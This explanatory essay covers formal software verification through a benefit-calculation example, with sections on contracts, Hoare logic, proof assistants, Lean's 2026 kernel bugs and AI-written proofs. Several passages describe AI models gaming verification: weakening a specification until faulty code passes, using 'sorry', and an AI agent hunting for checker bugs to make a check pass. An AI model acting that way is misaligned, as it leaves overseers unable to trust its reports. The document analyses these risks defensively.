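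Things get trickier when each module needs something from the other. Add a payments module to the benefit program, and suppose its programmers wrote it to open an account for a claimant once the intake module has marked her claim complete. The intake programmers, for their part, mark a claim complete once the account exists. Each team can prove its own contract:

- Intake: if the account eventually opens, the claim eventually becomes complete.
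- Payments: if the claim eventually becomes complete, the account eventually opens.

The two modules wait for each other forever, so the claimant's claim never becomes complete. Using each contract to supply the other's assumption would therefore lead to the false conclusion that every claim eventually does.

Circular reasoning of this kind is dangerous because it works in some cases but not others. *Open Systems in TLA*, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, gives a minimal example. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. Each process guarantees that its variable is always 0 if the other variable is always 0, and together they do keep both at 0. Each also guarantees that its variable eventually equals 1 if the other eventually does, but since both variables stay at 0, neither ever reaches 1.

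The difference is that a claim that something is always true, if it fails, must fail at some first moment. If c were the first variable to change from 0, its process must have copied a nonzero value from d, so d had changed earlier, which is a contradiction. A claim that something eventually happens can fail without any process violating its contract at a particular moment. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport state a general principle for combining contracts that assume one another, admit that it is circular and "not always valid", and work out conditions under which it is valid.

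Even for "always" claims, a badly worded contract can excuse a module's error because something else failed later. The obvious wording, "if the surroundings always behave, the module always behaves", has this flaw. Suppose the intake module returns a wrong income on Monday and the payments module corrupts a record on Tuesday. The intake module has technically kept its contract, because its surroundings did not always behave. *Conjoining Specifications*, by Abadi and Lamport, fixes this by requiring the module's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Monday's error then breaks the contract, because nothing else had gone wrong by then.

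Stating explicit times also helps. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on computer networks, makes time a variable in each component's invariant. In the benefit program, the two teams could promise to act within one day of each other. Proving that a claim is complete by day 10 would then require proving that the account is open by day 9, which requires proving that the claim is complete by day 8, and so on back to the day of the application, when neither had happened. The proof fails, which exposes the circular dependency before it affects a claimant.

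### Monthly income in a fortnightly formula

The contracts in the table specify that income is for one fortnight. Suppose two less careful teams leave this out, and employers report monthly income. The intake team's contract guarantees that its module returns the income the employer reported, in dollars, and that this income is at least 0. The formula team's contract requires x ≥ 0 and guarantees pay(x), as in the Dafny code above.

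Both teams can prove their modules correct, and a check at the point where the modules meet also passes, because it requires only a number that is at least 0. But a claimant who earns 600 dollars every fortnight earns 600 × 26/12 = 1,300 dollars a month. The agency owes her pay(600) = 300 dollars, but the program computes pay(1300) = 0, so she loses 7,800 dollars over a year. Claimants with steady earnings of up to about 92 dollars a fortnight, or of 1,200 dollars or more, get the right amount, so tests with an unemployed person and a well-paid one would not reveal the error.

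Stating the unit exposes the error, because the intake team can no longer prove that its code returns fortnightly income. To fix it, the agency has to collect fortnightly figures. Multiplying the monthly figure by 12/26 would turn 1,300 back into 600, but only people with steady earnings would get the right amount. Someone who earned the whole 1,300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next would again be assessed on averaged income, this time over a month instead of a year.

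A precise statement about the whole program gives further protection. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel on RISC-V with AI agents* (2026) gives a good example for an operating system kernel. Many AI agents working in parallel have produced the project's 1.6 million lines of Rocq proof. The main theorem about the kernel does not mention the specifications of the individual functions. If the agents write conflicting specifications, Rocq rejects the proof of the main theorem, so people can spend less time reading the intermediate specifications. For the benefit program, the corresponding theorem would be that the letter states the sum of pay(x) over the fortnights, where x is what the claimant earned in each one. The careless contracts do not imply this theorem.

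Language models have done worse on contracts between functions than on single functions. *Local Success Does Not Compose* presents a benchmark of programs with only two to five functions and no circular dependencies, and reports that models still struggle with the specifications that connect the functions. In *Vero* (August 2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues tested agents on 43 multi-module projects and found that they still fell short. The xv6 project suggests that agents can now get past this limit, at least when experts choose the main theorem and direct them.

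Someone has to compare the data with real payslips to check that an employer put fortnightly figures in the column labelled "fortnightly", because a proof about the program cannot establish this.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Some properties fail to carry over from the parts to the whole even when every contract is clear. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this for fairness. Their main definition concerns individuals. For any two people u and v, a measure D(u, v) states how much they differ in ways relevant to the task. A rule is fair if their chances of a favourable outcome, p_u and p_v, differ by no more than that:

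|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Two equally qualified people must therefore have equal chances.

One of their examples is a web page with space for a single advertisement. A grocery service and an employer compete for it, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. That is fair. The grocery service bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1, because Ana is much more likely to order groceries. By the grocery service's own measure, that is fair too. But people see the job advertisement only if the employer bids and the grocery service does not:

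- Ana: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
- Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

Ben is more than twice as likely to hear about the job. These probabilities are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair rules can combine unfairly in this way for any two tasks with nontrivial measures, however the page chooses between bidders. An employment office could also produce this pattern if it gave each job seeker one appointment a week and put debt interviews ahead of job offers.

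They also propose a remedy, which is to pick one of the two advertisers at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the space stays empty more often, and Ben's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.82 to 0.45.

This result is consistent with compositional proof being sound. The employer's contract covers its bids, but the fairness claim concerns what people see, so a proof of that claim from the two contracts would fail at the grocery service's share of the space. The mistake is to check the parts and assume, without proof, that the whole system is fair. Dwork and Ilvento draw the same lesson for testing, and they note that parts that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system.

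### What the boundary leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object more broadly that computer scientists describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of institutions such as courts, and that software is only one part of a court, so calling the software fair is an "abstraction error".

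The main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its makers may guarantee that it treats racial groups similarly, but the judge decides whether to detain anyone, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. Suppose the software recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases half of those flagged in the other, she detains 30 people from one group and 15 from the other. The guarantee about the software still holds, but it doesn't ensure that the two groups are detained at similar rates.

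Selbst and his co-authors also warn against moving software from one setting to another. For example, enforcing the precondition "x is the income for one fortnight" would have prevented Robodebt from using annual averages.

This criticism is strongest against claims of fairness. It is weaker against the claim that a program computes pay(x), which is a claim about the program itself. Even so, the notice module's contract covers only the text of the letter, not whether the letter reaches the claimant or whether she can understand it. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary to include at least one human element as well as the technical ones. For the benefit program, the agency could include the official who handles complaints and specify what she must do, and by when, if a claimant disputes an income figure.

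A related criticism is that dividing a program into modules changes how programmers think about their responsibilities. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The participants came from four continents and included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. They were recruited through public email addresses, personal contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants.

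Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components expected the client who deployed the service to take final responsibility for bias. A technical lead at a company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

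The sample is small, nearly all men, and drawn partly from the researchers' acquaintances and their contacts. The study also did not compare these participants with teams that work in a less modular way, so it cannot show that modularity causes this attitude. Profit, job descriptions and company size could explain much of it, and Widder and Nafus acknowledge that other forces contribute. Some participants did act on their concerns. One team kept postponing a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up, and another removed parts of a tool that would have made facial recognition too easy. Still, the interviews point to a believable risk for a benefits agency, where the intake team may regard wrong payments as the formula team's problem and vice versa.

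Parnas defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". But assigning responsibility for each part can leave nobody responsible for the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies rather than from any single supplier's decision, and may appear only once a customer uses the system. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace such a failure to its source, and each company can plausibly blame another.

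Widder and Nafus consider three responses: working within modules, strengthening the connections between them, or rejecting modularity in favour of software built slowly with the people it affects. Rejecting modularity may suit a small community project, but for a national benefit system it would remove the main practical way of checking the software, so strengthening the connections seems the better choice.

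### Finding the fault

Suppose again that the claimant who earns 600 dollars a fortnight receives a letter awarding her nothing. The notice module's contract requires the letter to list the income and payment for each fortnight, so she can see "income 1,300, payment 0" on every line. An auditor can check that pay(1300) is 0, which rules out an error in the formula, and that the payments add up to zero, which rules out an error in the total. The claimant's payslip shows 600, so the auditor can trace the wrong number to the intake module without reading any code.

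Division also gives the auditor smaller questions to answer. She can test the formula module on every whole-dollar income up to $2,000, but she could never test the whole program on every possible claim for a year. Dividing a program further does not always make it safer, however. Widder and Nafus cite some studies that found modular software easier to repair, and others that found more problems when programmers used too many small modules. Some researchers blame these problems on errors at the interfaces between modules.

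Under the careless contracts, the intake team could correctly reply that it had delivered what it promised, the income the employer reported. The fault would lie in the contracts, which together do not imply that claimants get the correct payment. An agency can make a named official responsible for the statement about the whole program and for the proof that the contracts imply it, so that someone is accountable for such a fault.

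## Building and checking the proof that code meets its specification

The five-step argument for the benefit program relied on common sense about what a loop does. A computer can check an argument only if every step follows a stated rule. Tony Hoare published a set of such rules in 1969, and most tools for verifying programs still build on them.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare's basic unit is a triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the contract's precondition and Q is its postcondition, so the formula module's contract is the triple {x ≥ 0} b := Benefit(x) {b = pay(x)}.

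| Part of the program | To prove | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Nothing | {Q with e in place of v} v := e {Q} |
| Sequence | {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q} | {P} A; B {Q} |
| Condition | {P and c} A {Q} and {P and not c} B {Q} | {P} if c then A else B {Q} |
| Loop | {I and c} A {I} | {I} while c do A {I and not c} |

The assignment rule works backwards. Suppose total ≤ 500 must be true after the program runs total := total + 100. Replacing total with total + 100 in that condition gives the condition that must be true beforehand: total + 100 ≤ 500, or total ≤ 400.

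The three-branch proof for a single fortnight used the condition rule informally. In the loop rule, I is the invariant. If one pass through the loop preserves it, any number of passes will. Another rule permits replacing P with a stronger statement or Q with a weaker one.

### Proving the benefit total

Here is the loop in the total module. The list x holds the incomes for n fortnights. Programmers usually count from zero, so x[0] is the first fortnight's income.

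```
total := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    total := total + pay(x[i])
    i := i + 1
```

Write S(i) for the sum of the first i payments, so that S(0) = 0 and S(i + 1) = S(i) + pay(x[i]). The agency wants total = S(n) at the end. The invariant is

total = S(i) and 0 ≤ i ≤ n

For the claimant who earned 0, 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, the total starts at 0 and then becomes 500, 600 and 600, which matches S(i) each time. The proof shows that the total matches S(i) for every list of incomes.

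1. At the start, total and i are both 0. Since S(0) = 0 and n is not negative, the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and i < n, so the program makes another pass. For the invariant to hold after i := i + 1, the assignment rule requires total = S(i + 1) and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n just before it. Applying the rule again to the line above requires total + pay(x[i]) = S(i + 1) and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n. The equation follows from total = S(i), and the inequalities follow from 0 ≤ i < n because i and n are whole numbers.
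3. The loop ends when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n is still true, i must equal n, and total = S(n).

Without the condition i ≤ n, the third step would establish only that i is at least n. Finding a suitable invariant is the creative part of the work. For example, total ≥ 0 remains true after every pass but is too weak to establish the right answer at the end, while total = S(n) would establish it immediately but is usually false at the start.

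These three steps don't prove that the loop stops, and a triple guarantees a result only if the program finishes. If a programmer deleted both lines inside the loop, each pass would change nothing, so the invariant would still hold and all three steps would still work. But for any claim of at least one fortnight, the program would run forever and the claimant would never get her letter.

A separate argument shows that the loop terminates. The quantity n − i is a whole number, it is positive whenever the program enters the loop, and each pass reduces it by one. The loop therefore stops after n passes. The argument correctly fails for the emptied loop, where n − i never changes.

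For some short loops, this second argument is extremely hard to find. One such loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that repeating these steps always leads to 1.

### Letting a solver do the algebra

A programmer who uses Dafny writes the contract and the invariants, and the tool does most of the remaining work. In Dafny the loop looks like this, where |x| is the length of the list and Benefit is the formula module:

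```
while i < |x|
  invariant 0 <= i <= |x|
  invariant total == S(x, i)
{
  var b := Benefit(x[i]);
  total := total + b;
  i := i + 1;
}
```

Dafny turns the annotated code into logical formulas, much as in the hand proof. The formula for one pass of the loop is

0 ≤ i < n and total = S(i) and b = pay(x[i]) ⇒ total + b = S(i + 1) and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n

The condition b = pay(x[i]) comes from the formula module's contract. Other formulas cover the start and end of the loop, the requirement that x[i] ≥ 0 when the program calls Benefit, and the decrease in n − i, which Dafny can usually work out on its own. Verus applies the same method to Rust programs.

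The tool then passes each formula to an SMT solver, which looks for values that would make it false. Take the faulty program that paid nothing at exactly 200 dollars. For its last branch, the solver looks for an income x that satisfies all of these conditions:

- x ≥ 0
- x is not below 200
- x is not strictly between 200 and 1,200
- pay(x) is not 0

The only solution is x = 200. The solver can find this error even if no one suspects the threshold. Once the programmer corrects the first condition to x ≤ 200, no solution remains, and the branch is correct for every income.

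Sometimes the solver reaches neither result, and instead reports "unknown" or runs until it hits a time limit. The benefit rule needs only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers, and a solver can in principle always settle such formulas. But no algorithm can settle every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers together. Functions defined step by step, like S, can also prevent the solver from finding an answer. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes simple-looking problems that take a solver hours, and says that regular users develop a sixth sense for what it can handle.

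A failure of this kind does not mean that the code is wrong. Suppose the agency also wants to prove that the total never exceeds 500n. Each payment is at most 500 dollars, but to bound the total the solver needs an argument by induction, which it may not find. The programmer can add the invariant total ≤ 500i, so that the solver only has to check one payment at a time. In harder cases she can insert intermediate assertions or prove a separate lemma.

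This convenience requires trusting more software. The solver and the program that generates its formulas are both complicated, and in everyday use nothing independently checks the solver's answer.

### Model checking and proof assistants

Model checking, which two groups developed independently in the early 1980s, does not require the programmer to write invariants. A basic model checker starts from a system's initial state and visits every state the system can reach. The method suits rules about the order of events, such as a requirement that an official record a finding before the system cancels a job seeker's payment.

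A small version of that system can be described by three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible states: whether the job seeker has missed her obligations, whether an official has recorded a finding, and whether the system has cancelled her payment. In the automatic version, the tool would trace the system from "no, no, no" to "yes, no, no" when she misses an obligation, and then to "yes, no, yes" when the computer cancels her payment. The last state breaks the rule, so the tool prints the steps that led there, which an auditor could follow without knowing formal logic. If cancellation requires a finding, the tool checks every reachable state and finds no violation, which proves that the rule holds for this model.

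Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts about one claim give about a million states, and two such claims together give about a trillion. Modern tools can often handle large sets of states at once by describing them with formulas. Even so, people often check a simplified model and then have to show separately that the code behaves like the model.

A proof assistant can handle any property that its user can state mathematically, but the user must help find the proof. The user writes commands such as "use induction on the number of fortnights", the software expands them into detailed steps, and the kernel checks the result. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a large program but users need to trust only the kernel.

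In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking its type, roughly as an ordinary compiler stops a programmer from adding a date to a sum of money. Lean keeps the complete proof object, so other programs can check it again.

Isabelle uses an older design by Robin Milner, which Paulson defends in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Only the kernel can create a value of type "theorem", and only by applying a rule of inference, so Isabelle doesn't need to store the proof.

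| | SMT-based verifier | Model checker | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | Contracts and invariants | The property, and often a model | Much of the proof |
| What it suits | Calculations in ordinary code | The order of events | Anything one can state mathematically |
| If the property is false | Often a counterexample | The steps that lead to the failure | A proof that nobody can finish |
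| Main thing to trust | Formula generator and solver | The tool, and the model's match with the code | The kernel |

All of these tools also depend on their rules of logic being sound. This is unlikely to be a problem for Lean. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that earlier work established that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory remains consistent when an assumption about very large infinite sets is added. Errors in the kernel's code are a more practical concern.

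### What a complete proof used to cost

The usual example of how much work such a proof takes is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009, its developers completed an Isabelle proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines long, met a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including about nine spent on methods and tools that other projects could reuse.

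According to the team's retrospective, which Langley cites, they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding. He adds from experience that one can work on a proof for hours before realising that the statement is false. Discovering this may be the most useful thing verification does for a claimant, though it is maddening for the programmer.

At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to one line of code, the nearly 20,000 lines of the French housing-benefit program would need about 450,000 lines of proof. That estimate is probably too high, because operating system code like seL4's manipulates memory directly and has to handle interrupts, while benefit code mostly does arithmetic. But it shows why agencies were not eager to try. In 1995, Hoare conceded that the world did not suffer much from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve.

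Formal proofs in mathematics have taken similar effort. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. He contrasts this with the 13 million lines of Lean that AI produced in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Sending the proof along with the program

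Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of Lean's checkers checks all of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and according to Hales, more than 700 people have contributed to it.

George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996 for what they called proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers, such as filters that select network messages, without risking a crash. The stranger does the difficult work:

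1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The supplier writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof.
3. The recipient's software works out from the program it received which formula has to be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the program runs.

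The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's tools. If someone alters the program in transit, the third step may produce a different formula, and the original proof will then usually fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

A contractor could deliver a benefit calculator to an agency in the same way, with the contract b = pay(x) in place of the safety policy. An ombudsman could then run the check herself. The recipient has to choose the policy, because the contractor could pick something easy to prove, such as that the payment is never negative.

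### Reading a claim that a proof "is checked in Lean"

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years putting mathematics into Lean, responded with a guide for readers, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposes four questions to ask about such code, especially when an AI model wrote it.

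First, does the formal statement match the informal one? Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this version in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because no valid proof exists. A specification that is too weak, like the contract that required only a payment between 0 and 500 dollars, is more dangerous for a claimant, because a faulty program can meet it. An impossible precondition is even worse. If someone mistypes an age limit so that a module's contract applies only to claimants who are under 18 and over 21, any program satisfies the contract. A valid proof is called vacuous when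 the statement it proves covers little or none of the intended behaviour.

Even experts can't always check a statement by reading a few lines. In another project, the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He also counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed so.

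Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. When he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer, he ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking is automatic, but few outsiders can afford the hardware for a proof that large.

The third question is whether the code proves the statement. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and to add new axioms, which could assume the conclusion. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A short command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For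 these it recommends comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof against a statement the user already trusts.

An ordinary success message from a proof assistant can be misleading. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked with its usual blue ticks. The proof exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a function for cutting up text and the behavior of its compiled version. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

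Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. Until the summer of 2026, many users would have thought that question rather paranoid.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the same trick could have produced an accepted proof that the program paying nothing at 200 dollars computes pay(x).

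De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled nested types. A programmer can define a family tree as a person together with a list of smaller family trees, which nests the type inside a list. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for such a definition. If the outer container had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply an expression that made no sense and derive False from it. The error was in the kernel's code, and the logic it was meant to implement remained sound.

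An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code catches the bad expression. The attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could write compiled files directly instead. The kernel therefore has to catch bad definitions on its own. Comparator did not protect against the bug either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

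The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. It was their second such repair in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of an AI model, although comparator did stop that one.

Nanoda checked the parameter, so it did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one. The false Collatz proof placed the bad expression where nanoda's bug would let it through, so the attack needed a different bug in each program. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean report, but the proof was checked with an older copy. An up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

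Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and the related HOL systems start from a few simple axioms and build complicated types and functions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson created Isabelle, so he is hardly neutral, but he admits that it has had soundness bugs too.

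The argument for a smaller kernel is convincing, but the one against independent checkers looks weaker after de Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to search the Lean kernel for more errors, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one he found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that people had relied on, but an agency worried about a dishonest supplier needs protection against bugs that someone could find by searching.

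By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a single command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the reasoning slightly circular. De Moura is more concerned about bugs in the compiler that translates con-leche into machine instructions. The developers therefore wrote a second version in Rust, which uses a different compiler, and the two compilers are unlikely to contain the same bug.

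An honest programmer at the benefits agency would almost certainly never have come across the Collatz bug, but a contractor who gets paid when the check passes, or an AI agent trained to make it pass, has a reason to look for another like it. The agency should therefore rerun the proof itself with several current checkers rather than accept a screenshot of a passing check.

### Proofs that nobody reads

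The best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), long predates these bugs. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have listened to the proof, refereed it, simplified it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere. Some errors survive even then. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

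They argued that proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull, and that no one tells a colleague about one. "Nobody is ever going to read it", they wrote of such a proof, so the process that makes mathematics reliable can never start. They also expected that even if someone built an automatic verifier, a programmer with a real system would only ever see the message "NOT VERIFIED".

That last prediction was wrong. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, points to seL4 and to CompCert, a verified compiler for C, as evidence that the paper was too pessimistic. The four-colour theorem now also has a machine-checked proof. With contracts, a proof can often carry over to a program that differs by a single line, though De Millo and his co-authors saw no reason to think it could. When the programmer replaced the three branches of the benefit formula with one line, she had to prove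 only that line again.

Machine checking also weakens the argument about readers, because nobody has to read 200,000 lines of Isabelle if a kernel has checked each step. People still have to scrutinise the kernel and the statement being proved, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, and everyone who uses the proof assistant has an interest in the kernel being right. In the Collatz episode this scrutiny was a social process, in which one person published a suspicious result, another isolated the cause and a third reviewed the repair. The conjecture's fame helped. A false proof that a benefit calculator is correct would surprise no one, and it might go unexamined for as long as Kempe's did.

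De Millo and colleagues had a stronger argument about specifications. They argue that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. Their example is the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 pay rates. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes the same contrast with mathematics, where it is usually clear what one wants to prove. The checkers that Lean's developers added in 2026 do not address this problem.

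The 1979 paper also argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. When an attempt to prove a program correct fails, a team under pressure may change the specification to fit the code. For example, rewriting a fortnightly specification to match the averaging program would have made the proof succeed without helping any claimants. An agency can guard against this by having someone outside the programming team approve every change to the specification.

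They also warned that confidence in a proof can make a system more fragile. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. This is a reason for the benefit program to keep the assertion that each payment is between 0 and 500 dollars, even after someone has proved it. The check takes almost no computing time, and the proof may rest on a faulty assumption about the hardware or the data.

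The paper did lasting damage to the field. According to Computational Complexity, funders cut their support for program verification and students were told to avoid it. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, Leslie Lamport said it made excellent observations but set up a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and the most naive of its supporters. Forty years after the paper, Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* that the editor of a collection of classic papers had heard the same complaint from a colleague, whose words Lipton used for his title.

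De Millo, Lipton and Perlis observed that nobody had ever verified "a Cobol system that prints real checks", a challenge particularly relevant to the benefit program. The French work on Catala comes fairly close to that kind of system, but its machine-checked proof covers a central step of the compiler, not the software that pays families.

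## Using AI to write the code, the specification and the proof

Until recently, an agency that wanted a full proof that its benefits software met a formal specification needed specialists who could spend years on it. Language models can now write much of the proof, and often the code too. They make many mistakes, but a proof checker catches the ones in the proof, so the method can work even when the model is unreliable.

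### The loop

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write verified code from a formal specification, and its procedure for doing this is a loop.

1. The model receives a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go, and fills them in.
2. A filter searches the answer for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's "sorry".
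3. The verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

Suppose the model receives the contract b = pay(x), and its first answer contains the familiar error at 200 dollars. Dafny fails to prove the last branch and reports where the problem is. The model changes x < 200 to x ≤ 200, and its second answer passes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". In rare cases a bug in the checker lets an invalid proof through, as with the false Collatz disproof.

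The loop gives no such protection against a wrong specification. Suppose someone mistypes the allowance in the definition of pay(x) as 300 dollars instead of 200. A model that writes the legally correct program now fails the check, and the error messages lead it to change the number. The resulting program passes verification but pays 350 dollars to a claimant who earned 600 dollars and is owed 300. If the model may also edit the specification, it can instead weaken the specification until faulty code passes. Bursuc and his co-authors let their models change the code and the proof but not the specification, and an agency should do the same.

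### Benchmark scores

The vericoding benchmark appeared in September 2025 with 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. After quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments. Off-the-shelf models achieved these success rates:

| Language | Specifications | Left after quality checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

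The scores in this table are not a fair ranking of the languages. Nearly two thirds of the Lean tasks come from a collection that the other two languages lack, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. The model also has to write more of the proof itself in Lean than in Dafny or Verus. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny code correct, scores had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

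Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the human authors had left something out of the original.

Scores are much lower when the model has to write the specification as well. In VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, the model gets an informal description and must write the specification, code and proof. On the problems taken from the website LeetCode, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.51 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1.88 percent. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports a gap of at least 75 percentage points between passing tests and completing proofs, for models up to Opus 4.7. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the projects of autumn 2026 suggest that these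 scores badly understate what AI can now prove.

### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library.

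Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about the compiled program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that Claude proved for those 239 entry points:

For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

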